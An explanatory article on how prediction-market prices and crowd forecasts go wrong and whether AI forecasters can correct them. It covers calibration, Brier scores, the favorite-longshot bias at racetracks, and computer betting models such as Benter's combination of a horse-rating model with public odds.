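# Can AI forecasters find systematic errors in prediction markets and crowd forecasts?

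## What does it mean for a market price or a crowd forecast to be biased?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. In a forecasting crowd, many people each give a probability, and a website pools the answers into one number. Journalists, investors and officials use both to estimate how elections, wars and interest-rate decisions will turn out. Here, *consensus* means either the market price or the crowd's pooled forecast.

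A market price or crowd forecast is biased when its errors tend to be in the same direction across a group of cases that someone could have identified beforehand, such as all contracts trading at 10 cents or all political contracts with a month to run. A forecast isn't biased just because it often misses, since even a 90% favorite sometimes loses. Biases are worth looking for because someone who knows the pattern can correct the next forecast before the event happens.

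### How a price becomes a probability

The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the standard contract, which pays a buyer of "Yes" $1 if the event happens before the contract expires and a buyer of "No" $1 if it doesn't. The losing side receives nothing. If "Yes" trades at 60 cents, people commonly read that as a 60% chance. Two major exchanges are Kalshi, which US federal regulators supervise, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, states in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that traders set the price by continuously buying and selling, whereas a sports-betting company typically controls its own odds. Trading on CFTC-registered exchanges passed $25 billion in 2025.

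Why should a price of 60 cents mean a 60% chance? A trader who believes the chance is 70% values the contract at 70 cents, so buying at 60 brings an expected gain of 10 cents. Someone who believes the chance is 50% expects the same gain from selling. The price settles where the amount people want to buy equals the amount people want to sell.

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) worked out how a market's price relates to its traders' beliefs. In their simplest model, traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. A trader with wealth w and belief q, facing a price p, buys w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales must sum to zero, so the price equals the average belief if rich and poor traders hold the same beliefs on average. If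 rich and poor traders differ on average, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth.

The economist Charles Manski showed that a market price can be a poor guide to traders' average belief. If traders have equal budgets and each stakes everything, then at a price of 33 cents a buyer puts up 33 cents per contract and a seller 67. A buyer can therefore take twice as many contracts as a seller, so the market balances only with two sellers for each buyer. Two thirds of the traders then think the chance is below 33%, but the price doesn't show how far below. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that traders with ordinary caution do not behave this way. In their calculations with moderately spread beliefs, price and average belief usually stay within about a percentage point of each other. The gap is smallest between 20 and 80 cents and largest near zero and one dollar, and its direction depends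 on the traders' appetite for risk. Even when the price matches the average belief, it can misstate the true chance, because traders can all be wrong together.

### Pooling forecasts without trading

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, users enter probabilities instead of trading. They can change their forecasts until the question closes, and they later receive a score. The site publishes the median forecast, giving recent forecasts more weight. In an example from its help pages, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws after the third day, it falls to 50%. By default, the site excludes bots' forecasts from the median.

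A median barely moves when one participant enters an absurd forecast, and a rich participant has no more influence on it than a poor one. But pooling can't remove an error that everybody makes. In describing the wisdom of crowds, Metaculus says that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, roughly 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen (Metaculus, *Less Noise, More Truth*). Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) discusses ten weather forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. Someone who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone tell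 the rainy occasions from the dry ones.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. (The 1950 version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its numbers are twice today's.) On the modern scale, the constant 30% forecast scores 0.21, while the real forecaster, who varied the probabilities, scored about 0.095.

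Now take a large set of contracts trading at 10 cents, of which 7% pay out. This would be a case of the favorite-longshot bias, the pattern in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less on average than bets on likely ones. A forecaster who repeats the price is off by 0.9 in 7% of cases and by 0.1 in the rest:

0.07 × 0.81 + 0.93 × 0.01 = 0.0660

A forecaster who says 7% does slightly better:

0.07 × 0.8649 + 0.93 × 0.0049 = 0.0651

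The difference in Brier score is 0.0009, the square of the three-point error. People who buy these contracts lose 30 cents of every dollar on average, but correcting the price improves the score by little more than 1%. A good Brier score for a market is therefore poor evidence that its cheap contracts are fairly priced.

### How many contracts it takes to see a bias

A gap between prices and outcomes can arise by chance, especially in a small sample. Suppose contracts priced at 10% pay 7% of the time in the long run. The share that pays in a sample of n contracts has a standard error (its typical distance from the long-run figure) of √(0.07 × 0.93 / n). Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. For a three-point gap, the standard error must be at most 1.5 points, which requires 0.0651 / 0.015², or about 290 contracts. If we instead assume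 the price is right and use 10% in the formula, we need 400.

Even with 400 contracts, the observed share will fall short of the two-standard-error line about half the time, because samples land on either side of the true rate. Detecting the bias four times in five takes more than 700. Comparing Brier scores instead of counting payouts takes about 1,160 contracts before the 0.0009 difference reaches two standard errors.

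All these figures assume that the contracts are independent, but on real exchanges they often aren't. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counted 802,863 Polymarket contracts but only 391,955 events, which are the platform's groups of related contracts. An event might include every contract on one match, or a dozen contracts on whether Bitcoin will be above different prices on a given day. If Bitcoin jumps that day, all twelve may pay out together, and they then provide little more information than a single contract would.

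*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured the calibration of Kalshi prices from tens of millions of trades. Accounting for correlation between trades on the same event made the standard errors roughly 50 times as large as treating each trade as independent. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the loss of evidence is like keeping only about one trade in 2,500.

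The way purchases are grouped can even reverse a result. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied Polymarket purchases at prices below 10 cents. When they gave every contract equal weight, they found a loss of 6.3 cents per dollar. When they pooled the purchases within each event and gave every event equal weight, they found a gain of 4.1 cents per dollar. Events with many contracts had worse returns, and the first method counts those events many times. Neither weighting is correct for every purpose, so the claim that longshots are overpriced is incomplete without a statement of what the average is taken over.

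### Three sources of error

A price can miss the outcome for reasons that call for quite different remedies, and the Brier score can be split into one term for each reason. Write p for the price, f for the share of contracts at that price that pay out, and y for the outcome. Let r be the probability that an ideal reader would give if they knew the price and everything public about the event. The price's Brier score is then exactly the sum of the averages of (p − f)², (f − r)², and (r − y)².

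Suppose, for example, that the ideal reader would assign a probability of 2% to half of the 10-cent contracts above and 12% to the other half.

| Source of error | Part of the 0.0660 | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.0009 | A regression on past prices and outcomes |
| Public information the price has missed | 0.0025 | A person or AI system that studies each event |
| Chance and private information | 0.0626 | No amount of public reading |

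Miscalibration needs no artificial intelligence. The remedy is recalibration, which means correcting a forecast by a formula fitted to past outcomes, using the forecast alone. Le uses a standard version that works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no":

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If b is above 1 and a is near zero, prices are too close to 50%. A slope of about 1.18 would correct a 10-cent price to a probability of 7% and a 90-cent price to 93%, without requiring any information about what the contracts cover.

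One formula for a whole exchange may be too crude. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi's sports prices are well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but become sharply less so as expiry approaches. The fix is to fit separate formulas by topic and time remaining, which still takes only a regression. In Le's Kalshi data, this could barely improve the Brier score in sports, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, where miscalibration makes up 0.001 or less of scores that run from 0.156 to 0.185. It could help more in politics, where miscalibration makes up 0.024 of a score of 0.119.

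A regression on prices alone can't distinguish the 10-cent contracts that should be at 2% from those that should be at 12%. Somebody has to read the court filing, the new poll or the fine print of the contract's rules, and an AI forecaster might be worth its cost for this work. A fair test should therefore recalibrate the market price before comparing it with the AI's forecast. Otherwise, the AI may get credit for a correction that a short formula would have made.

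Neither can remove the largest part of the error in the example, which is due partly to chance and partly to information that only insiders have. OpenAI, for example, fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets (Asterisk, 2026). When insiders trade, the price also comes to reflect some of what they know, which gives an outside forecaster a reason to hesitate when the price looks strange.

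An AI forecaster is a language model, often with search tools and several runs combined, that gives probabilities for future events. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that models which look up documents before answering come close to human accuracy on yes/no questions. In Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments, bots improved steadily but stayed behind elite human forecasters. ForecastBench, as Epoch AI describes it, continually compares AI models with the general public and with superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding forecasting record, on questions whose answers are not yet known. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) divides the score differences between AI forecasters into bias, information and noise, which is unsystematic scatter that averaging several runs can reduce. An AI forecaster can be useful even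 if it is less accurate than the market price. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored worse than the price on a set of heavily traded markets, but the best blend of the two outscored both. That blend gave the AI about a third of the weight, so the AI must have picked up information that the price did not reflect.

### Efficient markets and unprofitable biases

Economists have a strong default view about such gaps, called the efficient market hypothesis. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1991) states it as the claim that prices fully reflect all available information. In Burton Malkiel's version, quoted in lecture slides by Franzoni (2026), a market is efficient with respect to a particular set of information if revealing that information to every trader would leave prices unchanged. A market can pass this test for past prices but fail it for public news, or pass it for public news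 but fail it for insiders' private information. Fama sorts stock market research roughly by these three kinds of information.

Fama also calls the extreme version "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. The more sensible version, which he credits to Michael Jensen, says that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it brings in. A bias smaller than the cost of trading can therefore last indefinitely. On Kalshi, according to 0xinsider's *Kalshi fees explained*, a trader who accepts a waiting offer at 10 or 90 cents pays 63 cents per 100 contracts under the February 2026 schedule. A trader who pays that fee can't expect to profit from a half-cent bias at those prices. The three-cent bias in the example is larger than the fee, but to profit from it a trader must find someone willing to sell "No" at 90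 cents, leave the money tied up until the event is decided, and accept losing all of it seven times in a hundred.

Any test of efficiency also tests a theory of what the price should be, a difficulty Fama regards as more serious than costs. If traders demand payment for waiting or for bearing risk, a contract priced at 10 cents can pay out only 7% of the time without anyone having made a mistake. The price is still biased as a forecast, and a reader who wants only the probability can correct it to 7% without trading.

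## What did racetrack betting show about errors in public odds?

The oldest evidence of a regular error in public odds comes from horse racing. Thaler and Ziemba (1988), in *Anomalies*, explained that economists like the track because every bet has a definite end, when its value becomes certain. A stock has no such end, because its price today depends partly on what somebody will pay for it tomorrow.

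### How a betting pool sets the odds

American tracks use parimutuel betting, in which all stakes on a race go into one pool. The track deducts its cut, the takeout, and the people who backed the winner share the rest in proportion to their stakes. The bettors themselves set the odds by how they divide their money.

Suppose bettors put $100,000 on a race and the takeout is 17%. That leaves $83,000 for the winners. If the favorite has $40,000 of the pool and wins, each dollar on it returns $83,000 / $40,000, or about $2.08. A longshot with $2,000 on it would return $41.50 per dollar. In general, with takeout t and a share s of the pool on a horse, a winning dollar returns (1 − t)/s. If the horse's true chance is π, the expected return per dollar is

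(1 − t)π/s − 1

When every horse's share of the pool equals its chance, π/s is 1 and every bet loses 17% on average. Researchers can therefore treat the shares as the crowd's probabilities and check them against results, as they do with contract prices.

| | Favorite | Longshot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 40% | 2% |
| True chance of winning | 43% | 1.2% |
| Expected return | −11% | −50% |
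| Chance needed to break even | 48.2% | 2.4% |

The crowd in this example has a real favorite-longshot bias, but neither bet makes a profit. A pool has no equivalent of buying "No", so a bettor can bet against the longshot only by backing all the other horses. Splitting the money among them in proportion to their pool shares reduces the loss only from 17% to 16.3%.

A large bet also worsens its own odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias*, illustrate this with a two-horse race that has no takeout and $50 on each horse. One bettor knows that horse 1 has a 75% chance of winning. Staking $100 would raise horse 1's share of the money bet to the correct 75%, but the expected profit would be zero. The most profitable stake is about $36.60, which has an expected profit of $6.70 and raises the share to only 63%. The bettor therefore maximizes profit by leaving about half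 of the error in place, despite knowing the true probability and paying no takeout.

### What the races showed

*Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (Griffith, 1949) was the first study to document the bias. It used 519 races from spring 1947 at Churchill Downs, Belmont and Hialeah, plus 867 races from that August for selected ranges of odds. After adjusting for the takeout, which averaged 13%, and for the rounding down of payouts, Griffith found that horses at short odds won more often than their odds implied, and horses at long odds won less often. The odds matched the results at about a 16% chance of winning.

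Griffith was struck by the small size of the errors as much as by their pattern, and concluded that the odds were right on average. He repeated the count on all the races of August 1934 to see whether bettors short of money in the Depression behaved differently from the prosperous crowds of 1947. The crossover was almost the same, at 18%. Ali found the same pattern in 20,247 harness races in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (1977). Bettors overestimated low chances and underestimated high ones.

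Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) later used much better data in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, with records of all 6.4 million starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer (a profit of at least $100 per dollar staked) lost about 61%. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, and betting on horses at random lost 23%. Random betting lost more than the takeout, which was between 15% and 22% in the races they kept for analysis, because it spreads money evenly across the horses, while the crowd bets mostly on favorites. The pattern looked much the same in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones, although British bettors deal with bookmakers instead of a pool.

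These data did not support two well-known refinements. Thaler and Ziemba had suggested that bets on extreme favorites make a profit, but Snowberg and Wolfers found no such profit in any of their datasets. Several earlier studies had reported that bettors neglect favorites even more in the last race of the day, supposedly to win back their losses. Psychologists cited this finding widely, but it came from small samples, and in the larger data the last race did not differ significantly from the others.

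Hong Kong is the main exception to the favorite-longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers cite Busche and Hall, who in 1988 found no such bias in 2,653 races there, and a follow-up by Busche that confirmed the result in another 2,690 Hong Kong races and 1,738 in Japan. The samples were probably large enough to show the bias, because detecting the gap between 2% and 1.2% at two standard errors takes about 740 horses, and several thousand races should contain that many longshots.

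### Why would bettors overpay for longshots?

Martin Weitzman proposed in 1965 that bettors like risk. In his explanation, they judge the probabilities correctly and know that a 100/1 ticket is poor value, but may still want it for the chance of a large win. Other economists have added the pleasure of holding the ticket and the bragging rights if it wins as reasons to buy it.

Griffith thought bettors misjudge the chances. Laboratory subjects had recently done something similar, paying too much for gambles that were unlikely to win and too little for those that were likely to. The idea later became part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted a standard curve for this misjudgment to their returns, and it implies that bettors treat a 1% chance as if it were about 1.6%, and a 50% chance as if it were 49%. Such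 small distortions are enough to explain the returns, because at long odds a fraction of a percentage point is a large part of the price.

Disagreement can produce the bias even among people who are indifferent to risk and judge small probabilities accurately. In Ali's model, which Ottaviani and Sørensen work through, each person stakes the same amount on whichever of two horses looks like better value. Suppose the favorite's true chance is 68%, and half the bettors estimate it higher and half lower. If the favorite held 68% of the pool, only half of them would want to back it, so its share would fall. As it falls, more people find the favorite good value. With one plausible spread of opinions, its share settles at 60%. Manski's argument about prediction markets works the same way, since both depend on limits to how much a confident person can bet.

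Ottaviani and Sørensen have their own explanation, based on private information and the timing of bets. Much of the money arrives in the last seconds before a race, so people bet without knowing the final odds. In *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (2010), they imagine a two-horse race in which each bettor has a private tip that is right two times in three. Everyone follows their tip, and horse 1 ends with one more bet than horse 2. The remaining tips cancel out, so horse 1's chance is 2/3 however many people have bet. But its share of the pool depends on the size of the crowd:

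| Bettors | Horse 1's share of the pool | Horse 1's true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 101 | 50.5% | 67% |

None of the 101 bettors has made a mistake, because they couldn't see the final count before the pool closed. If they had seen it, they would have bet differently. With a single bettor, the error is reversed and the share is too extreme. The model therefore predicts the usual bias when many people have good information and the opposite bias when noise dominates.

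Lotteries fit the second case. Every combination of numbers is equally likely to win, and winners split the jackpot, so the most popular combinations have the lowest expected return. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite racetrack studies that found a weaker or reversed bias when there were few bettors relative to the number of possible outcomes. A taste for longshots would not by itself make the bias vary in this way.

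Takeout, the fee a track deducts from the betting pool, can add to the bias or cause it outright. Hurley and McDonough showed in 1995 that competing, well-informed bettors stop backing a favorite once the fee makes further bets unprofitable. With a 17% takeout, they stop backing a horse with a 70% chance of winning once it holds 58% of the pool. The other horse has a 30% chance but holds 42% of the pool, so its backers lose an average of 41 cents per dollar. This explanation still requires someone to bet on the weaker horse. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) suggests that these may be bettors who believe the "morning line", the odds a track publishes to predict how the public will bet.

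The economist Karl Whelan argues that earlier accounts of parimutuel betting can't explain a bias in competitive fixed-odds markets, where bookmakers quote odds that customers can see before betting. He shows that a bias can arise in these markets when gamblers disagree and bookmakers dislike risk. The bias may well have different causes in different markets.

### What exactas revealed about bettors

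Data on win bets can't distinguish a taste for risk from misjudged chances, because either can be made to fit any pattern of returns across the odds exactly. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore estimated both from win bets and tested which better predicted compound bets. Three such bets are the exacta (the first two horses in order), the quinella (the first two in either order) and the trifecta (the first three in order).

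Win bets on horses at 4/1 and 9/1 both lose about 18%, so under the misjudgment theory bettors are about equally accurate about the two. Their odds correspond to probabilities of 1/5 and 1/10. Assuming that the race for second is like a new race without the winner, the 9/1 horse's chance of coming second if the 4/1 horse wins is 0.1 / (1 − 0.2), or 0.125. An exacta with the 4/1 horse first and the 9/1 horse second then has a perceived chance of 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025, which means odds of 39/1. For the reverse order, the perceived chance is 0.1 × 0.2/0.9, or about 0.022, which means odds of 44/1. The average odds in the data were also 39/1 and 44/1.

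In the win pool, people accept much worse returns at 39/1 than at 4/1. If they do so because they are risk-lovers who enjoy long odds, they should accept similarly poor returns on an exacta with long odds, so it should pay less than the simple multiplication suggests.

Snowberg and Wolfers ran the comparison on hundreds of thousands of winning tickets. They converted each payout into the price of a contract worth $1 and measured the average error as a percentage of that price:

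| Compound bet | Number | Error if bettors love risk | Error if bettors misjudge chances | Misjudgment model closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% of the time |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misjudgment model also did better when they estimated the chances of finishing second directly from past races. In another test, they used exacta and quinella odds to predict which of the top two finishers had won. Across 60,288 races, the misjudgment model's predictions were positively related to the results, while the risk-loving model's were negatively related.

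This is good evidence against the simplest taste-for-risk theory, but it has limits. The better model still had an average error of 28%, which is large, and both models missed clear patterns in the data at long odds. The result also depends on the misjudgment model's assumption that bettors assess an exacta's winner first and then its runner-up. If they instead judged the whole exacta as one small chance and exaggerated it, the predictions would be identical to those for risk-lovers, as Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge. They rejected only the idea that bettors treat an exacta like any other bet at the same odds, whatever their reason for liking long odds.

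Evidence from team sports supports the opposite conclusion. Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020), in *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, studied 36,609 basketball and football games that offered two kinds of bet. A moneyline bet is on which team wins, so a bet on the underdog has a small chance of a large payout. A spread bet gives the underdog a head start of roughly the expected margin, so each side has about an even chance and the same payout. Underdogs were poor value in moneyline bets but not in spread bets on the same games. If bettors had simply overrated the weaker teams, underdogs should have been poor value in both. Moskowitz and Vasudevan conclude that people like lottery-style payoffs.

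The two results are partly compatible, because a bettor could estimate the margin correctly and still exaggerate a 5% chance of an upset, an error that would affect only the moneyline. The theory Moskowitz and Vasudevan favor, a later version of prospect theory, also gives small probabilities extra weight. They call this a preference. Snowberg and Wolfers call it a misperception but note that it could be a preference. Both studies suggest that people overweight small chances, but neither can establish whether people would stop if shown the correct numbers.

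### Which errors should last?

A forecasting system can correct the odds without knowing why they are wrong, because the recalibration described earlier needs only a record of past odds and results. The cause matters when the system applies that correction in another market or year. A formula that turns 2% into 1.2% would have improved forecasts at American tracks but made them worse in Hong Kong.

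If people bet on longshots because they enjoy them, publicizing the bias should change little, since they already know they are paying for the thrill. The bias would then last until people without that taste could profit by betting the other way. If bettors instead misjudge the horses' chances, publicity should do more, because those who learn the true chances can stop overpaying. Yet Griffith described the pattern in 1949, and American bettors were still losing 61% on extreme longshots half a century later. Snowberg and Wolfers suggest that the misperceptions are too small for an unbiased bettor to profit after the track's takeout. If so, lowering the takeout should shrink the bias more than publicity would.

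Some people already bet at lower costs because, according to *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018), those who bet away from the track get part of every stake back, win or lose. Many of them are thought to use algorithms trained on past races, and they tend to bet just before the close, when the odds are most informative. A rebate of 11 cents per dollar would make betting on the favorite in the opening example roughly break even, and an algorithm that could identify the better favorites would earn more. Such bets should shrink the bias.

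Disagreement among bettors persists even when they read about the bias, but it should affect the odds less if well-informed people can stake more. When the bias comes from late private information, bettors may understand it and still be unable to act, because the information is revealed only in the final odds, after betting has closed. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) shows that the bias would vanish if people could revise their bets after seeing the final odds. An outside forecaster only has to state a probability, so it can use those odds immediately.

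Traders on an exchange can see the current price and respond to it, so this last source of error should be much weaker there. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that traders at every level of experience lost money on cheap Polymarket contracts. They found losses even in markets without reported fees, so closed pools and takeout can't account for them.

Longshots have usually won less often than their share of the betting pool implies, so the historical record supports an AI system that rates a longshot below its share. A system that rates one above its share needs strong evidence about that particular horse. For example, if horses with 2% of the pool normally win 1.2% of the time, a forecast of 3% makes this horse two and a half times as likely to win as others at the same odds.

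## How did computer models first beat a betting crowd?

At most tracks the favorite-longshot bias was too small to cover the takeout, so bettors needed a larger error to profit. Researchers in the 1980s looked for one by comparing a track's betting pools with each other and studying the horses' records. William Benter, a professional gambler in Hong Kong, then combined data on horses with the public's odds and won a fortune.

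### Using one pool to price another

American tracks run separate pools for win bets, place bets (which pay if the horse finishes first or second) and show bets (which pay if it finishes in the top three). In *Efficiency of the Market for Racetrack Betting* (1981), Hausch, Ziemba and Rubinstein looked for place and show bets that were underpriced given the odds in the win pool. They treated each horse's share of the win pool as its probability of winning, and calculated the chance of every possible finish by multiplication, as for an exacta. Then they compared the results with the money in the other two pools.

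Suppose the win pool gives five horses chances of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. Multiplication then gives the favorite a 69% chance of finishing first or second. In the place pool, the track deducts its takeout, returns the stakes on the top two horses and splits what remains equally between their groups of backers. If the favorite also has 40% of the place pool and the takeout is 17%, a place bet on it loses about 9% on average. If the favorite has 25% of the place pool, and the other horses share the rest in proportion to their win chances, the same bet gains about 19% on average.

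The system made substantial profits on data from two tracks, Santa Anita in California and Exhibition Park in Vancouver. Hausch, Ziemba and Rubinstein also built a model to check that luck could not explain the result. Because a large bet lowers its own payout, the best stakes were hard to calculate, so they supplied an approximation that a bettor could use in the short time before a race. *Transactions Costs, Extent of Inefficiencies, Entries and Multiple Wagers* (Hausch and Ziemba, 1985) extended the approximation to virtually any track and size of bankroll. Ziemba recalls in *Dr. Z's Place & Show Racetrack Betting System* (2019) that he tried the system with the mathematician Ed Thorp at the first Breeders' Cup in November 1984.

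This method requires no knowledge of horses. It works when the odds in two betting pools are inconsistent with each other, but not when the crowd has misjudged a horse in every pool. Benter thought such systems found bets too rarely and earned too little, according to a summary of his work, *Bill Benter (1994) Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (2020).

### Rating the horses

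Bolton and Chapman (1986), in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, tried to estimate each horse's chance from its record, its jockey and the conditions of the race. They used a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for predicting which of several options will come out on top. The model gives each horse a score V, a weighted sum of its characteristics, and converts the scores into probabilities:

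chance of horse i = exp(V_i) / sum of exp(V_j) over all horses in the race

Three horses with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, get chances of 51%, 31% and 19%. A computer chooses the weights that make the results of past races as probable as possible. Because Bolton and Chapman had only 200 races, they also used the order in which the other horses finished behind the winner. The runner-up beat every horse except the winner, so the contest for second place is almost another race.

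They tested betting strategies on races they had held back from the fitting. A strategy of small bets that avoided longshots appeared profitable even after the takeout. That result called for caution, because with 200 equal bets at 4/1, each with a 20% chance of winning, the standard error is 14 cents per dollar staked, so a true profit of 10% would be hard to distinguish from luck. Chapman later applied a 20-variable model to 2,000 Hong Kong races in *Still Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* (2008) and found clear evidence of profits from equal win bets. With 2,000 bets, the standard error in the example falls to 4.5 cents.

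### Benter's model and what it lacked

*Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008; first published in 1994) described five years of betting with a model of this kind. The model used a horse's current condition, its past results, the circumstances of those results (such as the strength of the competition), the conditions of the coming race, and the horse's preferred distances and surfaces.

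Much of the work went into defining these inputs. To measure a horse's distance preference, Bolton and Chapman had used a variable that equaled one if the horse had run three of its last four races at less than a mile. Benter instead predicted where the horse should have finished in each past race, using everything except distance, and compared those predictions with the actual finishes. He kept whichever version of a variable most improved the forecasts, even if he saw no common-sense reason for it to matter. The number of past races a horse had run was one such variable, and it was among the most significant.

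Collecting the data and building a model with a clear advantage took five person-years, and making the operation highly profitable took another five. By the end of their first season, in summer 1986, Benter and his partner Alan Woods had lost $120,000.

If a gambler uses a model of this sort alone, it can be far too optimistic about the horses he backs, even if it is well calibrated across all horses. Trainers and stable staff know about secret workouts, the jockey's intentions and whether the horse ate its breakfast. None of this was in Benter's database, but Benter's report notes that people who know such things bet accordingly, and their money changes the odds. The gambler backs horses that the model rates well above their odds. The crowd may have underrated these horses, or the model may lack information that other bettors have.

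### Combining the model with the odds

Benter's solution was to treat the model and the public as two experts and fit a second logit model to their opinions. If f_i is the first model's probability for horse i and π_i is the public's, the combined probability c_i follows

c_i ∝ f_i^α × π_i^β

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled so that the chances in each race add up to 1. The exponents α and β determine how much each estimate counts, and the computer chooses them to fit past results. The values of f must come from races that the first model has not been fitted to, because any model fits its own training races too well and would get too much weight if they were used again. If α is zero, the formula simply recalibrates the odds.

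In a three-horse race, the model might give chances of 50%, 30% and 20% while the public gives 30%, 45% and 25%. With both exponents set to 0.5 for illustration, the first horse's combined chance is about 40%. Hong Kong's takeout averaged around 19%, so a winning $1 bet on this horse would return $2.70. The expected profit per dollar bet is 35 cents using the model's estimate alone, but only 7 cents using the combined estimate.

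Benter set his stakes with the Kelly formula, which gives the fraction of wealth to bet for the fastest long-run growth. In this example, the formula gives a stake of 21% if the model is right and 4% if the combination is right. If the combination is right and the gambler keeps staking 21%, the bankroll shrinks by about 2% per bet, even though every bet has a positive expected return. Benter warned that overestimating the advantage by more than a factor of two makes the bankroll shrink, and advised staking only a half or a third of the Kelly amount.

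He measured accuracy with a version of R² based on the probability that each forecast gave to the winner. The score is 0 for a forecaster who gives every horse in a race the same chance and 1 for a forecaster who is always certain and right. The last column below converts his figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the forecasts would give the winner if every race had ten horses.

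| Forecast | R² | Typical probability for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Public odds | 0.1218 | 13.2% |
| Benter's model | 0.1245 | 13.3% |
| Combination | 0.1396 | 13.8% |

The model was barely more accurate than the public, but combining the two produced a much larger gain because their errors differed. The combined forecast used details from the database that few bettors had weighed properly, as well as news from the stables that was already reflected in the odds.

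The improvement still looks small beside a 19% takeout. A gambler who divided the whole bankroll among the horses in proportion to the combined chances would have gained about 4% per race without the takeout, but lost about 16% with it. The profit came from betting only on horses whose combined chance exceeded the public's by enough to cover the takeout, and leaving the rest of the bankroll unbet.

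Busche and Hall had found no favorite-longshot bias in Hong Kong, so correcting the odds by a formula could have gained little. The improvement must have come mostly from information about particular horses.

### A less accurate forecast can add more

Another of Benter's comparisons shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to a forecast's usefulness. He compared a simpler model with nine variables to a set of probabilities based on the picks of about 48 newspaper tipsters. The two were almost identical in accuracy, and both were clearly less accurate than the public. He then combined each with the odds.

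| Forecast | R² alone | R² combined with the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Public odds | 0.1237 | |
| Nine-variable model | 0.1016 | 0.1327 |
| Newspaper tipsters | 0.1014 | 0.1239 |

The nine-variable model improved on the R² of the public's odds by 0.0090, while the tipsters improved on it by 0.0002. The odds already reflected nearly everything in the tipsters' picks, because bettors read the newspapers and study much the same facts as tipsters. The model weighed the horses' records differently from the public, so it had more added information, meaning information about the outcome that the consensus does not already contain. Benter judged his models by their gain over the public's R² and found that larger gains were associated with larger profits in simulated betting.

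He bet real money on around 470 races a year, making a profit in four of five seasons and losing about 20% of the starting capital in the other. On its own, this record would be weaker evidence than the fit statistics, because gamblers who go broke seldom publish reports. But Benter kept winning. He said he won about $3 million in the 1990–91 season, after he had added the public odds, and Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* puts the eventual total at close to a billion dollars.

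### What computer bettors have done to the odds

Other gamblers used Benter's report as a manual. The Hong Kong Jockey Club, which runs the city's racing, began publishing technical data and color-coded its odds boards to show large swings in betting, so that the public could see which horses the syndicates were backing. In North America, a small number of computer teams now place roughly 30% of the money bet at major tracks, according to Canadian Thoroughbred. *What Computer-Assisted Wagering Means for the Future of New York Horse Betting*, in Saratoga Living, reports that track operators partly own some of these teams.

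Only the tracks and betting companies know exactly how much the computer teams bet, but New York's racing authority created something close to an experiment by offering two "Pick Five" bets a day. Each is a bet on the winners of five races in a row, with the same takeout and minimum stake, but computer teams may enter only the early one. *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing* compared the share of each pool that arrived in the last betting cycle before the start, when computer teams are thought to place much of their money. At Aqueduct's winter meetings, that share rose from 8.4% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025 for the early bet, and from 2.2% to 9.4% for the late one. The 2025 gap suggests that the teams supply about a fifth of the early pool. Last-cycle money also rose from 17.5% to 44.3% of the exacta pool, but only from 11.0% to 16.8% of the win pool, where New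 York restricts the teams.

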